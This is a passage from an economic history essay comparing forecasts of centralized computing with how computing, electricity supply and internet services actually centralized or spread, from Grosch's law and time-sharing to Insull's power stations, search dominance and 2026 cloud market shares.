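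Later data suggested an even larger advantage. Kenneth Knight studied computers introduced between 1944 and 1967, and compared machines from the same year so that general progress would not distort the result. He found that power rose with cost to the power of about 2.5 in scientific work and 3.1 in commercial work. These exponents give the following figures for a machine with 100 times the power of another:

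| Exponent | Cost of the larger machine | Cost per calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no economies of scale) | 100 times | 100% |
| 2 (Grosch) | 10 times | 10% |
| 2.5 (Knight, scientific) | 6.3 times | 6.3% |
| 3.1 (Knight, commercial) | 4.4 times | 4.4% |

Computer users paid for staff, buildings and supplies as well as rent. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) examined 1,039 federal government installations and found that doubling the rent raised total expenses by only about 70%. By that estimate, a machine with ten times the rent and 100 times the power would have 5.8 times the total expenses, so each calculation would cost 5.8% as much. However, Selwyn fitted this relationship to averages for eight size classes, which hides how much individual installations differed.

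Prices were also an unreliable measure of economies of scale, because a dominant manufacturer could have set them to make large machines look attractive, whatever they cost to build. Selwyn thought this unlikely because there were a fair number of manufacturers. But IBM had 74% of the American computer market in 1967, and its nearest rival had 5%. IBM's share alone contributes 5,476 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, about three times today's threshold for a highly concentrated market.

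### Selwyn's test on nearly 10,000 computers

Regulators wanted to know whether large computers really saved money. In November 1966, the FCC began an inquiry into the growing interdependence of computers and telephone lines, and into whether it should regulate the combination. Economists had long justified regulated monopolies for gas and water by arguing that competing suppliers would waste money on duplicate facilities. If computing was a necessary service and had similar economies of scale, the same argument might apply. History of Computer Communications' *The Remarkable Growth in the Use of Computers* recounts that the prospect of extending regulation to computers set AT&T, which was regulated, against IBM, which was not.

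Selwyn asked why most installed computers were small if large machines were so much cheaper to use. Large machines might have had disadvantages that did not appear in the price. To find out, he used the survivor method, which judges the efficiency of a plant size by whether plants of that size survive in the market. The economist George Stigler's version tracks each size's share of an industry's output over time. If small plants produce a shrinking share, they are probably inefficient, whatever the reason.

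Selwyn studied computers at a single point in time, because the technology changed so fast that machines from different years were hardly comparable. His data covered nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries. He treated each computer as a plant and compared the size of the computers in each industry with the size of that industry's factories and other establishments.

He reasoned that if large computers had no advantage, an industry with establishments twice as large would use computers twice as powerful. If they did have an advantage, small firms would already be renting larger machines than they needed, and computer power would differ less between industries. He found that doubling the average establishment size raised average computer power by only about 35%, and rent and operating expenses by even less. He concluded that firms behaved as if economies of scale were significant.

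The data showed no sign that efficiency stopped rising with size, even at the largest machine on the market, so Selwyn thought the most efficient size might be larger than any yet built. This supported the idea of a utility, but he did not recommend a regulated one. He wanted the government to remove obstacles to sharing first, and said that a utility might never emerge.

Selwyn's test was weaker than the number of computers suggests. A firm that doubles in size can rent a second computer of the same kind. Its average computer then stays the same size even if large machines have no advantage, so his method could wrongly indicate economies of scale. Because his data came from a single point in time, he also had to assume that firms had already settled on the best sizes, an assumption he called perhaps heroic. Differences between industries explained only about 40% of the variation in computer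 size, and few of the machines were time-shared. Most importantly for the forecast, his data could show which existing computers were efficient, but not what a new kind of computer would do.

### The costs of sharing

Even if large machines were cheaper, sharing one added to the cost. Greenberger warned in 1964 that supervising many users' programs and moving them in and out of memory could raise the cost to several times what a simple calculation suggested. Long jobs also ran into serious delays at busy times. He hoped that computers designed for time-sharing would largely eliminate the extra cost and that charging more for some kinds of use would reduce the delays.

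Under Grosch's law, the cost of each calculation falls with the square root of a machine's power. If sharing triples that cost, the large machine must be nine times as powerful as the small one to break even. If sharing multiplies it by ten, the large machine must be 100 times as powerful. Greenberger's overhead would have made a modest shared system more expensive than small separate machines, but a sufficiently large one could still have been cheaper.

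Fano reported that the equipment for time-sharing made each MIT installation about 50% more expensive than an ordinary one. Selwyn noted that software added to the cost, perhaps as much as $6 million for one large system. Strangers using the same machine also needed protection from one another, which made the software more complicated. Selwyn doubted that programmers could keep making such systems larger without the overhead cancelling the savings.

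Many firms also wanted their own computer because it brought prestige, kept their records on the premises, and was available for urgent jobs. Nearly every firm had custom programs that were expensive to move to another computer. A company that spent little of its budget on computing might not think the savings from sharing were worth the trouble.

The cost of the telephone line turned out to be an even bigger problem. Baran (1967) observed in *The Coming Computer Utility* that computing was getting cheaper so fast that communication was now the main cost limiting a shared system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm pays $100 a month for computing on its own machine, or $10 on a shared one plus $20 for the line. Sharing is much cheaper. If all computing then becomes ten times cheaper but the line still costs $20, the firm pays $10 to use its own machine or $21 to share. Its own machine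 is now the better choice, even though Grosch's law holds exactly in both cases.

Regulation made the lines more expensive than they had to be. Combining many users' traffic on one line could save money, but Baran noted that this was illegal unless all the traffic belonged to a single company. The rule favoured large companies regardless of how efficient their computers were, and Baran recommended removing this advantage.

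### The boom and decline of commercial time-sharing

The first commercial time-sharing services opened in 1965. By 1968, according to *All About Computer Time Sharing Services*, time-sharing was the hottest topic in the industry and a favourite of Wall Street. The boom extended to computer services more broadly. In 1966, about 800 service bureaus, which sold computer time and data processing, had revenue of $650 million and were growing by 40% a year. The share price of one young firm, University Computing, rose from $1.50 to $155 over three years.

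The boom ended in 1969, when interest rates rose and technology shares fell. History of Computer Communications also attributes this to telephone charges, which made time-sharing unprofitable when the user was more than about 100 miles from the computer. McCarthy's optimism about nationwide competition depended on local equipment that let many users share a long-distance line, so his view conflicts less with this account than it seems to.

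GE is an example of how difficult the business was. In 1969 it believed it had 40% of the time-sharing market and expected that market to become most of the industry. A year later it sold its computer-making business to Honeywell but kept its American and Canadian time-sharing services. It reportedly refused as much as $200 million for them, even though they had never made a profit.

*Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) finds that time-sharing survived the crash and remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolete. Time-sharing may also have reduced computer sales for a while. After allowing for prices and economic growth, Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz estimate that growth in the number of computers shipped slowed from about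 20% a year before 1965 to about 11% a year from then until 1978. They note that this is consistent with firms renting time instead of buying machines, but does not prove it.

The forecast therefore described part of the market reasonably well for more than a decade. A critic would have found it impressive in 1968 but called it a failure in 1985.

### Smaller computers from new companies

While the large manufacturers competed to sell big machines, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. These were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, the large central computers that most corporations rented from IBM. A department or laboratory could afford its own minicomputer, so it had much less reason to share a computer with others.

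The next step came from Intel, a chip maker that was not trying to compete with mainframes. Langlois (2021), in *Disintermediation*, traces it to 1969, when a Japanese manufacturer asked Intel to design parts for a calculator. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, thought the plan too complicated and suggested one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to different tasks. By 1971 Intel had a working microprocessor, a computer's processor on a single chip.

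In January 1975, a small firm in Albuquerque advertised the Altair, a computer kit built around one of Intel's later microprocessors. It sold for $379, slightly more than GE had charged in the 1960s for a month of shared access to a large computer. The kit came without a keyboard, screen or software, so it was hardly a substitute. Its maker had told a bank to expect 400 sales but received about 4,000 orders.

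More useful machines soon followed. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs offered their design to their employers, Hewlett-Packard and Atari, and both turned it down. They founded Apple instead. Its revenue grew from $750,000 in 1977, when it introduced the Apple II, to $983 million in 1983. Because no young company could make a whole system alone, many others supplied the disk drives, programs and extra circuit boards. The low price of the chip and the openness of these early machines let thousands of people contribute to a technology that had seemed to require a giant company.

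### How a new kind of machine overturned the scale estimate

Researchers in the 1980s tested whether Grosch's law still held. In *Grosch's law re-revisited*, Ein-Dor (1985) grouped computers by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A large mainframe could still be a better bargain than a small one without being a better bargain than a microcomputer.

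Grosch's formula shows how this can happen. If k is 1 for mainframes, a machine costing 1 has a power of 1 and a machine costing 10 has a power of 100. If a new class of computer has a k of 100, a machine of that class costing 1 also has a power of 100, which matches the large mainframe at a tenth of the price. The formula still compares mainframes with each other correctly, but buyers are no longer limited to mainframes.

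Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further and found no economies of scale. Under constant returns, ten small computers cost the same as one large computer with ten times the power, so firms can put their machines wherever is convenient. Mendelson pointed out that this mattered for whether to centralize computing.

These two results do not fully agree, since Ein-Dor still found economies of scale within each group. The Shape of Code notes that critics faulted the statistics of the later studies, and says the public data is too sparse to settle whether mainframes kept their economies of scale after the years Knight covered. Either result is enough to undermine the case for a computer utility, because both remove a giant machine's advantage over a small one of a different kind.

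The forecasters' estimate of economies of scale was sound for the machines of their day, but they wrongly assumed that future computers would be larger and smaller versions of the same machine. Economies of scale remained in the industry, but many came to depend on the number of chips a factory could sell rather than the size of the computer. The Altair's maker, for example, ordered processors in volume and paid $75 each, when the list price was $360. Component production could therefore favour large companies while computers spread to millions of owners.

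### Why large organizations kept their mainframes

Large organizations took much longer to switch from mainframes to smaller machines than the price of a microprocessor would suggest. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, found that the mainframe's share of computer spending in the American market as a whole fell sharply from 1970 until the mid-1980s. They found that the data centres of large organizations, however, still relied heavily on mainframes throughout the 1980s and switched to smaller machines in large numbers only in the early 1990s. The figures leave out personal computers, so the mainframe's share of all computing fell even more steeply.

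The new arrangement was called client/server computing. A personal computer on the user's desk, the client, handled the screen and simple tasks. It sent requests over a network to a server, often a powerful small computer, which kept the shared records. An organization could keep one central database without running everything on one large machine.

Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute the delay to what they call co-invention, the work users must do to make a new technology useful. A bank replacing its mainframe with servers had to convert decades of programs for accounts and cash machines and change the procedures its staff had built around them. Hardware was only a fifth to a quarter of a typical data centre's budget, so a difficult conversion could easily cost more than even free hardware would save.

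To test this explanation, they used surveys covering more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. Organizations with complex or unusual applications were slower to change, as the theory predicts. The evidence did not support either of two popular alternatives, that manufacturers had locked in their customers or that computer departments had obstructed the change to protect themselves.

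Even during the early switch to servers, mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing, though more slowly, while server capacity grew faster and faster. Mainframes could therefore lose market share long before people stopped using them, and counting mainframes alone would have hidden the change.

### How accurate the forecast was

The forecast contained several claims, and they did not all fail together:

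| Claim | Who made or considered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will sell computing over telephone lines | McCarthy in 1961, Irwin, Fano | Correct for businesses, but too early for the general public |
| Homes will have terminals connected to large computers | Greenberger, McCarthy | Homes first got computers of their own |
| Companies with their own computers will be rare | GE | Wrong |
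| One or two giant firms will dominate the utility | Greenberger | Wrong for the utility, though IBM dominated mainframes |
| The utility will be a regulated monopoly | Greenberger, as a possibility | Did not happen |

The forecasters were most accurate about what people would do with computers. Greenberger described universal credit cards, automated stock trading and shopping from home. McCarthy expected people to read newspapers and books on a screen, and thought that a talented high school student could compete with *The New Yorker* for readers. These predictions did not depend on whether the processor was in the customer's home or in a distant building.

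The forecasters were less accurate about where computing would happen. McCarthy expected the price of a suitable home terminal to fall from about $10,000 in 1970 to between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. Electronics prices did fall steeply, as he expected, but this let households buy whole computers instead of terminals. Remote service has since partly returned as cloud computing, so the computer utility looks less mistaken today than in 1985.

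Greenberger's claim about giant firms is the hardest to score. IBM dominated mainframe manufacturing, much as he expected for the utility. But this did not give IBM control of computing, because the minicomputer and the personal computer created markets in which its share of mainframes mattered much less. In 1970, IBM's near-monopoly would have seemed secure to anyone who measured only mainframes, although mainframes were starting to lose their share of the computer market.

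The first signs of this were visible at the time. Baran had identified the problem with communication costs by 1967, and dozens of companies were selling minicomputers by 1972. Yet according to History of Computer Communications, people who followed the mainframe business knew about the minicomputer start-ups but did not count them as competitors, because minicomputers could not yet do a mainframe's work.

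## How electricity supply centralized while its use spread

Electricity was the model for the computer utility, yet people also cite it as an example of decentralization. Its use did spread, as the steam engine that drove a whole factory gave way to a small motor on every machine, and later to many motors in every home. But in the United States, generation centralized, moving from tens of thousands of private plants to large power stations, most of them owned by regional monopolies.

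### A plant in the basement or a wire from the street

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station opened in New York in 1882 with 59 customers. It was a central station, which generates electricity in one place and sends it over wires to paying customers. A hotel, department store or factory could instead install an isolated plant, a generator on its premises for its own use.

Isolated plants had advantages over early central stations, which supplied low-voltage direct current and lost so much energy in the wires that each could serve only a few blocks. Platt explains in *The Electric City* (1991) that large buildings needed steam boilers for heating anyway, so their owners often saw a generator as a simple addition. Even in 1907, the engineering writer H. S. Knowlton called the choice between the two "a most difficult problem" for many industrial managers (quoted in Giberson, *The Central Station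 and the Isolated Plant*). Central stations could generate more cheaply by then, but they also had to pay for distribution, and few of their operators knew what it cost to reach a particular customer.

The Census Bureau's *Central Electric Light and Power Stations 1907* (1910) gives totals of 50,000 isolated plants and 3,620 central stations for 1902, and 65,000 and 4,714 for 1907. However, the bureau calculated the 65,000 by assuming that isolated plants had increased at the same rate as central stations, so these figures cannot show which kind was growing faster.

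Output is a better guide. *On the Efficiency of US Electricity Usage since 1900* (Ayres, Ayres and Pokrovsky, 2004) reports that generators outside the utility industry produced 58% of American electricity in 1902 and 53% in 1912. Many of them belonged to street railways. Central stations did not overtake these non-utility generators until 1917.

### What factories generated and what they bought

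Census figures compiled by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, show how factories changed. The first two columns give the capacity of their electric motors in thousands of horsepower:

| Year | Motors run on bought electricity | Motors run on the factory's own electricity | Bought share of motor capacity | Bought share of all factory power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 183 | 311 | 37% | 2% |
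| 1904 | 428 | 1,089 | 28% | 3% |
| 1909 | 1,669 | 2,913 | 36% | 9% |
| 1914 | 3,707 | 4,684 | 44% | 17% |
| 1919 | 8,965 | 6,647 | 57% | 32% |
| 1925 | 15,116 | 9,976 | 60% | 44% |
| 1929 | 21,794 | 12,050 | 64% | 53% |

The last column also takes account of the factories' own steam engines and water wheels, which supplied nearly all their power in 1899. In 1929, bought electricity made up more than half of their power capacity.

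Early in the shift to central supply, between 1899 and 1904, factories added motors run on their own electricity faster than motors run on bought electricity. Self-generation then quadrupled between 1909 and 1929, even as its share of motor capacity fell from 64% to 36%. Corporate mainframes later also grew in capacity while losing market share.

These figures measure the capacity of the motors, not the energy they used. A motor that drives one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, so factories installed far more motor capacity than they needed at any moment. The last column therefore probably overstates the share of work done by bought electricity. The split between bought and self-generated electricity is more reliable because it compares electric motors with other electric motors.

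### Why large stations became cheaper

Alternating current let one station serve a much larger area because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current, and the energy lost in the wire falls with the square of the current. Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, ran the Chicago Edison Company from 1892. In *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*, a lecture at Yale, Insull (1916) recalled raising the voltage on one set of cables from 2,250 volts in 1897 to 9,000 in 1900. At four times the voltage, the cables need a quarter of the current to carry the same power, so they lose a sixteenth as much energy.

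The steam turbine, in which steam spins blades instead of pushing a piston, then made large generators much cheaper to build and run. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) finds that economies of scale in generation were not significant until turbines arrived. Turbines cost less than steam engines of the same capacity, and their cost per unit fell faster with size.

When Insull planned his first turbine station, General Electric (GE) offered him a 1,000-kilowatt machine. He insisted on 5,000 kilowatts, and GE agreed to take the machine back if it failed. His company's generating units grew from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 5,000 in 1903 and 35,000 in 1915. The company scrapped its first four turbines after a few years to make room for larger ones. This cost more than $1 million, which Insull thought the savings had repaid in about three years. Nationally, the average fuel needed to generate a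 kilowatt-hour fell by 78% between 1902 and 1932.

#### Pooling customers with different peaks

Batteries were expensive and inefficient, so an electricity supplier needed enough generators for its busiest moment, and many of them stood idle the rest of the time. Engineers measure how well a supplier uses its equipment by the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory needs most of its power during the day and an apartment building needs most of its power in the evening. Loads are in kilowatts:

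| Customer | Day (10 hours) | Evening (5 hours) | Night (9 hours) | Energy per day | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1,280 kWh | 53% |
| Apartment building | 10 | 80 | 10 | 590 kWh | 31% |
| Both together | 110 | 100 | 30 | 1,870 kWh | 71% |

With isolated plants, the two customers need 100 + 80 = 180 kilowatts of generators. A central station can serve both with 110 kilowatts, because their peaks come at different hours. That is 39% less generating capacity for the same electricity, and the saving doesn't depend on large generators being cheaper than small ones. If both customers peaked in the evening, the station would need 180 kilowatts and pooling would save nothing. A supplier therefore gains more from a varied set of customers than from a large number of similar ones.

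Insull told his Yale audience that his Chicago system had a load factor of 40% or 41%. He estimated that also supplying the isolated plants' owners and the steam railroads would raise it to between 50% and 60% and cut the cost of interest and depreciation by about a third. By his own figures, the saving would be a third only at a load factor of 60%, and about a fifth at 50%. He had an obvious interest in the larger estimate, but an isolated plant would have found either saving hard to match.

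Pooling also favoured regional companies over city ones. Insull described a city where demand peaked in the afternoon, while demand in the surrounding area peaked in the morning. Separate companies supplied the city and the surrounding area, so each had idle generators when the other was busiest.

### Insull's prices and purchases

Insull needed prices that would attract customers at quiet hours. His company had charged a flat price per kilowatt-hour, as gas companies did. But gas companies could store their product and electricity companies couldn't, and interest on the investment in plant and equipment made up about 70% of an electricity company's expenses. In 1894 he learned of a meter, invented by Arthur Wright in the English town of Brighton, that recorded a customer's highest demand as well as total consumption. From 1898, Chicago customers paid a high price for an initial amount of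 electricity that depended on their peak demand, and a lower price for the rest.

For example, a company might calculate how much electricity a customer would use in 30 hours at peak load, charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour up to that amount each month, and charge 5 cents after that. A shop that uses 10 kilowatts of lighting for one hour a day and a bakery that runs a 1-kilowatt motor for ten hours a day both use 300 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. The shop pays 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour, or $45 in total. The bakery pays 15 cents each for the first 30 and 5 cents each for the other 270, or $18 in total. The shop pays more because it needs ten times as much generating capacity.

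The new prices cut the average household's cost per kilowatt-hour by 32%. Insull signed up street railways at very low rates, and by 1909 a handful of transit companies used almost twice as much electricity as all his other customers combined. He also set up a company to pipe steam heat into downtown buildings, which removed the buildings' main reason for keeping boilers.

Not all of Insull's methods made electricity cheaper. In 1892 he asked GE not to sell generating equipment to anyone else in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and Platt reports that GE's president readily agreed. Over the next six years, Insull's company bought 15 rival companies and plants for $2.7 million, about half of it for goodwill rather than equipment. Platt argues that central-station monopolies resulted from business decisions, public policy and consumers' preferences, not from "the inexorable logic of the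 machine".

The timing in Chicago suggests that costs mattered too. Insull had a near-monopoly of the city's central stations by 1898, but building owners and manufacturers still installed 121 new isolated plants in 1900 and 107 in 1903. New installations fell to 17 in 1910, after turbines and lower prices arrived. Insull's purchases of other companies therefore help to explain why Chicago had only one large electricity company, but not why customers stopped building their own plants.

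Existing isolated plants lasted much longer. In 1916 Insull estimated that they still accounted for 264,500 kilowatts of demand in Chicago, compared with 338,000 for his company's light and power business.

### A motor on every machine

While generation moved out of the factory, motors spread through it. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine notes that all the shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Manufacturers replaced this system in stages:

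1. A large electric motor replaced the steam engine, but the shafts and belts stayed.
2. Several motors each turned a short shaft that drove a group of machines.
3. Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

The third arrangement used less energy, but energy was usually 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so halving energy use would have saved at most 1.5% of those costs. The larger gain came from reorganizing the work. Without shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of production, move heavy parts with overhead cranes, and start or stop one machine at a time. In 1901 an engineering professor summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same machines, floor space and number of workers. These firms had chosen to convert, so the gain for a typical factory may have been smaller.

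An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but motors on individual machines did not become the usual method until about 40 years later, in the late 1910s and the 1920s. The change was slow because machine makers had to redesign their tools, and few factory owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Organizations that moved off mainframes in the 1990s faced a similar delay while they converted their programs and procedures.

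Having more motors did not make factories more independent. A mill with its own steam engine could stockpile coal and choose among suppliers, while one with a motor on every machine but no generator would stop at once if the local electricity company cut it off.

Electricity also spread through American homes, from about 8% of them in 1907 to 67% in 1932. By then, the household price had fallen to about a third of its level at the start of the century. Ayres and colleagues report that lighting's share of household use fell from 65% in 1926 to 34% in 1941 because people were buying other appliances. The share of households with a refrigerator rose from 10% in 1930 to 90% in 1950.

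Cheap electricity reached many farms only with government help. In 1932, 11% of farm homes had electricity. The federal government began subsidizing rural cooperatives in 1936, and by 1950 almost 80% of farms were connected.

### Regional monopolies and their regulators

In 1898 Insull told the electricity industry's national association that governments should grant companies exclusive territories and, in return, set their prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. This would protect the companies from competitors and make a public takeover less likely. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin created regulatory commissions in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon followed. The commissions could control a company's prices, borrowing and service.

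Regulation sometimes did little to restrain companies. When Chicago set maximum prices for electric lighting, it accepted Insull's own calculations. But he still needed governments for some of what he wanted. In his Yale lecture, he predicted that a regulator would one day order the owners of isolated plants to stop wasting money on them, which he had no power to do himself.

Ownership became much more concentrated than it would have been with separately owned local monopolies, because holding companies bought controlling stakes in utilities across many states. In the late 1920s, the 16 largest controlled more than 75% of American generation. Holding companies often owned other holding companies, which let investors control utilities with small stakes. If an investor owns just over half of a holding company, which owns just over half of a second one, which owns just over half of a utility,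 the investor controls the utility with an indirect stake of little more than an eighth.

Even so, that 75% was split among 16 companies. If their shares had been equal, they would have contributed only about 350 points to a national Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Their real shares were unequal, so the true figure was higher. But a household with only one possible supplier faced a local index of 10,000, the score for a monopoly.

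Insull's group collapsed during the Depression. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which put holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission forced most of the large groups to break up into regional systems. This divided ownership but left the large power stations and local monopolies in place. The government also became a competitor, and by 1941 federal dams and other publicly owned plants supplied 12% of utility generation.

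### The partial return of independent producers

The advantage of larger power stations eventually shrank. During the 1960s, the average size of thermal plants more than doubled, but the fuel they needed per kilowatt-hour fell by only about 3%. Utilities still generated 97% of American electricity in 1979.

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required utilities to buy electricity from certain independent producers, including factories that generated power and useful heat together. By 1991 the utilities' share had fallen to 91%. Later reforms gave independent generators access to the utilities' transmission lines, and the independent generators' share grew much more. Many of them own large power stations, so the reforms decentralized ownership more than production.

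Rooftop solar panels are closer to the old isolated plant because their owners generate some of their own electricity. Small solar installations, most on homes and businesses, produced about 2% of American electricity in 2024. Most owners stay connected to the grid because they need power after dark and can often sell their surplus during the day.

For most of the twentieth century, then, electricity production was concentrated, its use was widespread, and control was divided among regional companies and the governments that regulated them. Economies of scale left most places with a single supplier, which differed from region to region. Much of the saving came from larger generators and from pooling customers within reach of the same wires, so a company gained more from connecting the next town than from owning a distant utility. When holding companies extended their control across the country,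 Congress had the power to break them up.

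## How the internet spread and its services concentrated

The internet has several layers that different organizations can run, so no company owns it in the way that electricity companies usually owned both the power stations and the wires to their customers. Cables and radio links carry data, computers exchange it using protocols (shared technical rules), data centres store and process it, and the public uses services such as search, email and social media. Anyone may use the protocols free of charge, yet a few companies dominate some of the services that rely on them. People can therefore cite the internet as evidence for diffusion or for concentration, depending on which layer they look at.

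### How networks joined without a central owner

A traditional telephone call reserved a line from one end to the other, even while nobody was talking. Packet switching instead divides a message into small pieces, each carrying its destination address. The pieces can take different routes, and the receiving computer puts them back in order.

Sharing a link saves a lot of capacity. Suppose ten people each send data 10% of the time, at unrelated moments. Reserving a line for each person would require capacity for all ten. A shared link with capacity for three is enough 98.7% of the time, and the rest of the time some packets wait. Insull's power stations needed fewer generators because they pooled customers in the same way.

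In 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, used packet switching to link computers of different makes in a network called the Arpanet. According to Langlois, AT&T repeatedly told the researchers that the method would never work, and only leased them lines. Other networks soon appeared, but they could not exchange data with one another. In 1973 Robert Kahn of ARPA and Vint Cerf of Stanford began designing the protocols that joined them, now known as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer an address, and each router along the way only has to determine where to send a packet next. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at the two ends, which resend any data that gets lost.

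*A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999), which Kahn also helped write, explains that earlier methods of connecting networks, apart from circuit switching, made one network a component of another. Kahn wanted networks to join as equals. Each would keep its own internal design, the machines between them would keep no record of the conversations passing through, and nobody would control the operation of the whole. A university could join by connecting to one existing member and following the protocols. The number of connected computers grew from about 2,000 in 1985 to 159,000 in October 1989, mostly because whole networks joined.

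Some parts of the internet remained centralized. Two computers cannot share a name or an address, so someone has to keep a single authoritative list. ICANN, a nonprofit in which governments, companies and users have representatives, oversees the list of names. Use of the software that runs on the protocols can also become concentrated. StatCounter, which counts visits to a large sample of websites, estimated that Google's Chrome browser accounted for roughly 70% of the world's web use in 2025.

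### Cables and the right to connect

Far fewer companies can enter this layer, because laying cables takes money, land and permission. The National Science Foundation paid for the main American links of the late 1980s and barred commercial traffic from them. Congress relaxed the rule in 1992, and by 1995 private companies, including AT&T's competitors MCI and Sprint, had taken over. Langlois thinks the deregulation of AT&T helped, because it had strengthened such competitors. In some other countries, the telephone monopoly gained control of computer networks. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 essentially required local telephone companies to connect any service on request. Governments therefore did a good deal to make this layer open.

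Comcast and Charter, the two largest American broadband companies, each had about 30 million customers in 2025, or roughly a quarter of the market. But many homes have only one or two wired suppliers available, so national shares understate a local supplier's power, as they did with electricity.

Physical links can also fail without anyone misusing them. *Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services* (Combs, 2026) reports that several large services had trouble on the same day in June 2026, while the network company Cloudflare was investigating a cut fibre cable in eastern North America. Engineers can guard against a cut cable by adding another route, but that doesn't protect against a company that everyone has to go through.

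### Why the closed services lost

In the 1980s and early 1990s, most Americans who went online at home used a closed service such as CompuServe, Prodigy or America Online (AOL). They dialled into the company's central computers and typically paid a monthly fee plus a charge per minute. The company selected the articles and shops they could reach. These services came close to what the forecasters of the 1960s had imagined, except that customers connected from a computer instead of a home terminal.

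France's state telephone company launched Minitel nationwide in 1982 with free terminals. Thousands of independent businesses sold services through it, but the telephone company controlled the connection and the billing. Like the internet, Minitel carried data over a packet-switched network, so packet switching alone does not make a network open. Newcomers also need the right to attach their own equipment and offer services without the network owner's approval.

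In 1991 the European physics laboratory CERN began distributing the World Wide Web, software by Tim Berners-Lee that let anyone on the internet publish pages on their own computer and link to anyone else's. An open network like this can gain more features than a closed service even if most new ideas fail. Suppose a closed service adds 100 good features a year, while 10,000 people each try one idea on the open network. If 95% of those ideas fail, the open network still gains 500 features, and nobody has to predict which ideas will work.

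Customers of the closed services wanted to email people outside them, so the companies connected to the internet. Customers could then find elsewhere what the companies were charging for. AOL adapted, and by the end of the century it was the most popular way for personal computer users to reach the internet, but the internet had made its private content much less valuable. Minitel survived until 2012, which suggests that an established closed network can last a long time alongside a more capable open one.

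### What concentrated search, social media and content delivery

Anyone could start a website, but attracting as many users as the leader was much harder. StatCounter put Google's share of web searches at about 90% in 2025, which alone contributes 8,100 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Concentration in social media is harder to measure because people use several apps, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported in late 2025 that about 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day. Cloudflare relayed traffic between about a fifth of all websites and their visitors.

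Social and messaging services benefit from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join. Suppose that one messaging service has 80 users, another has 20, and users of one cannot message users of the other. A newcomer will probably choose the larger service because it lets them reach more people. If the two services connected, a newcomer could reach all 100 users from either. The larger service would lose its advantage, so the company that runs it has a good reason to refuse. The advantage is smaller in practice, because most people want to reach a few friends rather than everyone, and they can install both apps.

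Search depends more on data. An engine learns from which results people click, and this matters most for unusual searches. If one search in a million concerns a rare disease, an engine with 900 million searches a day gets 900 examples and one with 40 million gets 40. Better results attract more searches. Extra examples help less once an engine has many, so data alone probably cannot explain a 90% share.

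Fixed costs matter more in content delivery, where a company such as Cloudflare keeps copies of websites in many cities so that pages load quickly. If a network of servers costs $10 million a year, a website that built its own would pay the full amount, but 1,000 websites sharing one would pay $10,000 each. Sharing also reduces the spare capacity they need, because traffic rarely surges at all the sites at once.

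Convenience strengthens all these advantages because people tend to keep the services that came with their device. According to evidence in the US government's antitrust case, Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, presumably because it expected many users to keep the default.

Defaults can also displace a market leader. Netscape had 85% of the browser market at the end of 1996. Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows, and AOL made that browser its default in exchange for an icon on the Windows start-up screen. Netscape's share collapsed. Its lead gave it little protection from a company that controlled the operating system, though users mostly exchanged one dominant supplier for another. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998.

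### Why open standards were not enough

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, RFC 9518) argues that open standards may be necessary to keep the internet decentralized but are not sufficient, because the causes of centralization are often economic or legal. It was published in the RFC series, where engineers publish the internet's standards, but it is not itself a standard and gives Nottingham's view rather than the engineers' consensus.

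Email is his clearest example. It is federated, meaning that independently run servers can exchange messages, and anyone may set one up. But defences against junk mail have made running a server increasingly difficult. A large provider may also treat a small server's messages as unwanted, and the small operator can do little about it. Many organizations therefore have a big company run their email, even though the protocol is as open as before.

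The chat protocol XMPP also lets independent services exchange messages, but it has a different weakness, which is that this feature is optional. Many of the largest operators left it out to keep their users inside one service, as we would expect from the example of 80 and 20 users.

Standards can still limit what a powerful company can do. Network operators could once read and alter web pages in transit. After encrypted connections became common, they could see only basic routing information unless the reader's device or the website deliberately gave them access. Nottingham also recommends standards that make it easier to change suppliers, and notes that laws can require companies to connect with competitors when a voluntary standard cannot.

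### Cloud computing in 2026

Cloud companies rent out processing and storage in their own data centres. Entering the business on a large scale is extremely expensive. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. Even so, the market is less concentrated than search. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives the following shares of a market worth $168 billion in that quarter, from the analysts at Synergy Research Group:

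| Company | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Points added to the 2026 index |
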